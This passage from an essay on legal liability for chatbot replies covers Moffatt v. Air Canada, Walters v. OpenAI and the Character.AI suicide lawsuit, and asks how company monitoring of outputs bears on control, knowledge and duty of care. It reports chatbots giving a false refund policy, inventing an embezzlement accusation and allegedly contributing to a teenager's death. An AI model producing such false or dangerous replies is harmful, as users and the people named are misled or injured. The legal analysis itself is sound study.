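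Barthold (2026) disagreed in *AI + 1A*, arguing that companies express themselves when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. The digital rights group EFF warned that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Wu's theory partly addresses this concern, because he thought the First Amendment would apply if there were evidence of a motive to censor, even where software is otherwise only a tool.

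### An airline's refund and a false accusation

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer without needing any of these theories. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded completed trips. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

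Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the chatbot's wrong information as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that reasonably relying on it caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its representatives said, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

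The decision has limited weight. Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Rivers inferred a lack of reasonable care mainly from the contradiction on the website, without examining what checks the airline had made. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a small step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. But the decision shows how a company can be held responsible for a chatbot's reply that contradicts its own policy and that presumably nobody there endorsed.

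A case in the US state of Georgia had the opposite outcome. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Judge Tracie Cason allowed the case to proceed in January 2024 without a detailed explanation. Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

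Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length the three separate reasons Cason gave. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

The remaining reason, fault, is the most relevant to monitoring. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. He argued that releasing a product known to invent facts was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the higher standard of "actual malice" by showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false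 or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. According to the order, as quoted by the think tank AEI, he had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false.

Differences in the facts help reconcile the two results. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl did not believe ChatGPT and Walters lost nothing. Air Canada also knew its own refund policy and could expect customers to ask about it, so one test question would have exposed the error. OpenAI could not have checked in advance for every false claim ChatGPT might make about anyone. By the same reasoning, Amazon should find it harder to excuse a wrong answer about its own return policy than one about a stranger's court case.

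The Georgia ruling may also protect voice assistants less than it protected ChatGPT. Riehl saw warnings on a screen, whereas a smart speaker usually gives its answer without one. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubted that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. In England, someone in Walters' position would have to prove serious harm to their reputation, which Tedone noted is difficult when replies vary and nobody knows how many people saw the false one. Usually only the company could count them, by searching its logs.

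### The Character.AI case

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after spending a lot of time talking to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true.

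The companies argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but said that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The companies had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining what made them alike.

Conway relied on a distinction from a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that take a particular position, the program carries out their choice. If they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which ones those are, it is less clear that anyone has chosen a point of view. Conway thought the chatbot's replies looked more like the second case.

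AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision a mistake. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argued that strings of words are obviously speech, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who was speaking. He noticed that the companies had avoided this question by relying on listeners' rights, which let them claim protection for the words without admitting to publishing them. That would help them if someone later sued them for defamation. Wu had made a similar complaint about Google, which claimed a publisher's rights for its search results while denying responsibility for the sites it listed.

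Conway also ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Goldman considers this distinction illusory because design is part of what a company expresses. The objection seems too strong for age checks, which a court can judge without reading the chatbot's replies. It is more convincing for another alleged defect, the characters' human mannerisms, which consist largely of words.

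No higher court settled the matter. The free speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and four others, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Conway had only declined to decide whether the replies were speech, so her ruling is weak support for the claim that they are not.

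### How much control monitoring gives

A company that writes response rules, has people rate replies and retrains its model looks much like an editor. Editors express themselves through what they publish, so the replies seem to be the company's speech. Barthold uses this reasoning to argue for constitutional protection, but an injured user could use it to argue that the company should be held responsible for the replies, as an editor would be for what it publishes. The strength of either argument depends on the type of control.

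| Practice | Control over a single reply | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write the answer | Complete | The exact words, in advance |
| Staff write instructions for a model | Partial, with side effects | The instructions, but not the reply |
| Software filters replies before delivery | Can withhold a reply | Little, unless someone reads the alerts |
| Reviewers sample the logs | None, because the user already has the reply | Faults in the sampled replies |
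| A user complains | None over that reply, some over later ones | A particular fault, from that date |

A newspaper's editors read an article before printing it, whereas a company's reviewers see only a small share of an assistant's replies, after users have received them. If they check 0.2 percent, the share Google reported for audio clips in 2019, nobody at the company examines 499 of every 500 replies, so the company is not editing those replies in any ordinary sense.

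The argument that editorial control makes a company the speaker is much stronger for the company's rules than for individual replies. When Amazon decided that Alexa should not promote political candidates, it made the kind of choice that Barrett described as expressive. But no one at Amazon chose the words Alexa used to make a case for Kamala Harris. A law that forced Amazon to drop its neutrality rule would interfere with the company's own message in a way that a lawsuit over a false accusation Alexa made up would not.

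This also means a company can consistently claim control over its rules and deny control over a particular sentence. But the protection for its rules then doesn't cover the sentence, and the company may still be liable for harm the sentence causes.

Monitoring can also show what a company knew. OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT invents facts, but Cason held that this alone did not make it negligent. Knowing about a particular fault is more serious. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The admission came too late to prove that Air Canada had known about the fault when Moffatt booked, but a customer who got the same answer a month later would have had a much stronger case.

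The same would apply to a false accusation. Suppose 30 users report that an assistant keeps calling the same innocent person a thief, and a reviewer confirms it. The company could no longer say that nobody there could have known. If the only warnings had come from a safety classifier and no one had read them, a court would have to decide whether those warnings count as the company's knowledge.

### Whether liability would discourage companies from looking

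If knowing about a risk can make a company liable, it may seem safer for the company not to know. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required her to show that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, not merely that it was careless in not knowing. Her evidence included warnings by Google employees that users might read too much into a language model's words. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference of actual knowledge. Garcia would have had less evidence against a company that had never studied the risk. Goldman objected that Google might have dealt with the employees' concerns later, which the judge could not consider so early in the case.

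In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's message, partly because Prodigy screened what people posted. The ruling gave online services a reason to stop screening. Congress responded in 1996 by passing a law that keeps online services from being treated as the speakers of other people's posts. It is unsettled whether that law covers replies written by a company's own model.

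Under a rule based on what they know, companies would still monitor their assistants a lot, because they want the assistants to do ordinary tasks correctly, such as playing the right song. But they would have less reason to search for rare dangers, and more reason to delete logs early or avoid putting concerns in writing.

A duty of care can change this, because the company is then held to what a reasonable company would have done, regardless of what it knew. Rivers applied such a standard to Air Canada. In the Character.AI case, Conway held that a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it may have to reduce the risk or take precautions. Those precautions can include looking for faults.

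An example shows the effect on a company's costs. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that an assistant has a fault that makes it give a dangerous dose for a common medicine. Checking for the fault would cost $1 million, and repairing it would cost another $2 million. Leaving it in place would cause $20 million of harm.

Checking, and repairing if necessary, costs the company an average of 1 + 0.25 × 2 = $1.5 million. If the company is liable only for faults it knows about, not checking costs it nothing. If it is also liable for faults that a reasonable check would have found, not checking costs an average of 0.25 × 20 = $5 million, so checking is cheaper.

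This works only if courts can tell what a reasonable check is. Walters lost partly because he brought no evidence of what one would be, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company's efforts led the industry. Goldman pointed out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller competitors may not. A future plaintiff could use companies' published monitoring practices to argue for a particular standard, such as testing common medical questions before launch and acting on repeated complaints. Plaintiffs would then have less to measure a company against if it published less about its monitoring.

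People also have to sue before the company pays. If only a fifth of the harm in the example led to successful claims, not checking would cost the company $1 million on average, half a million less than checking. Many wrong answers cause losses closer to Moffatt's C$650.88, and few customers would spend months pursuing an airline to recover that much.
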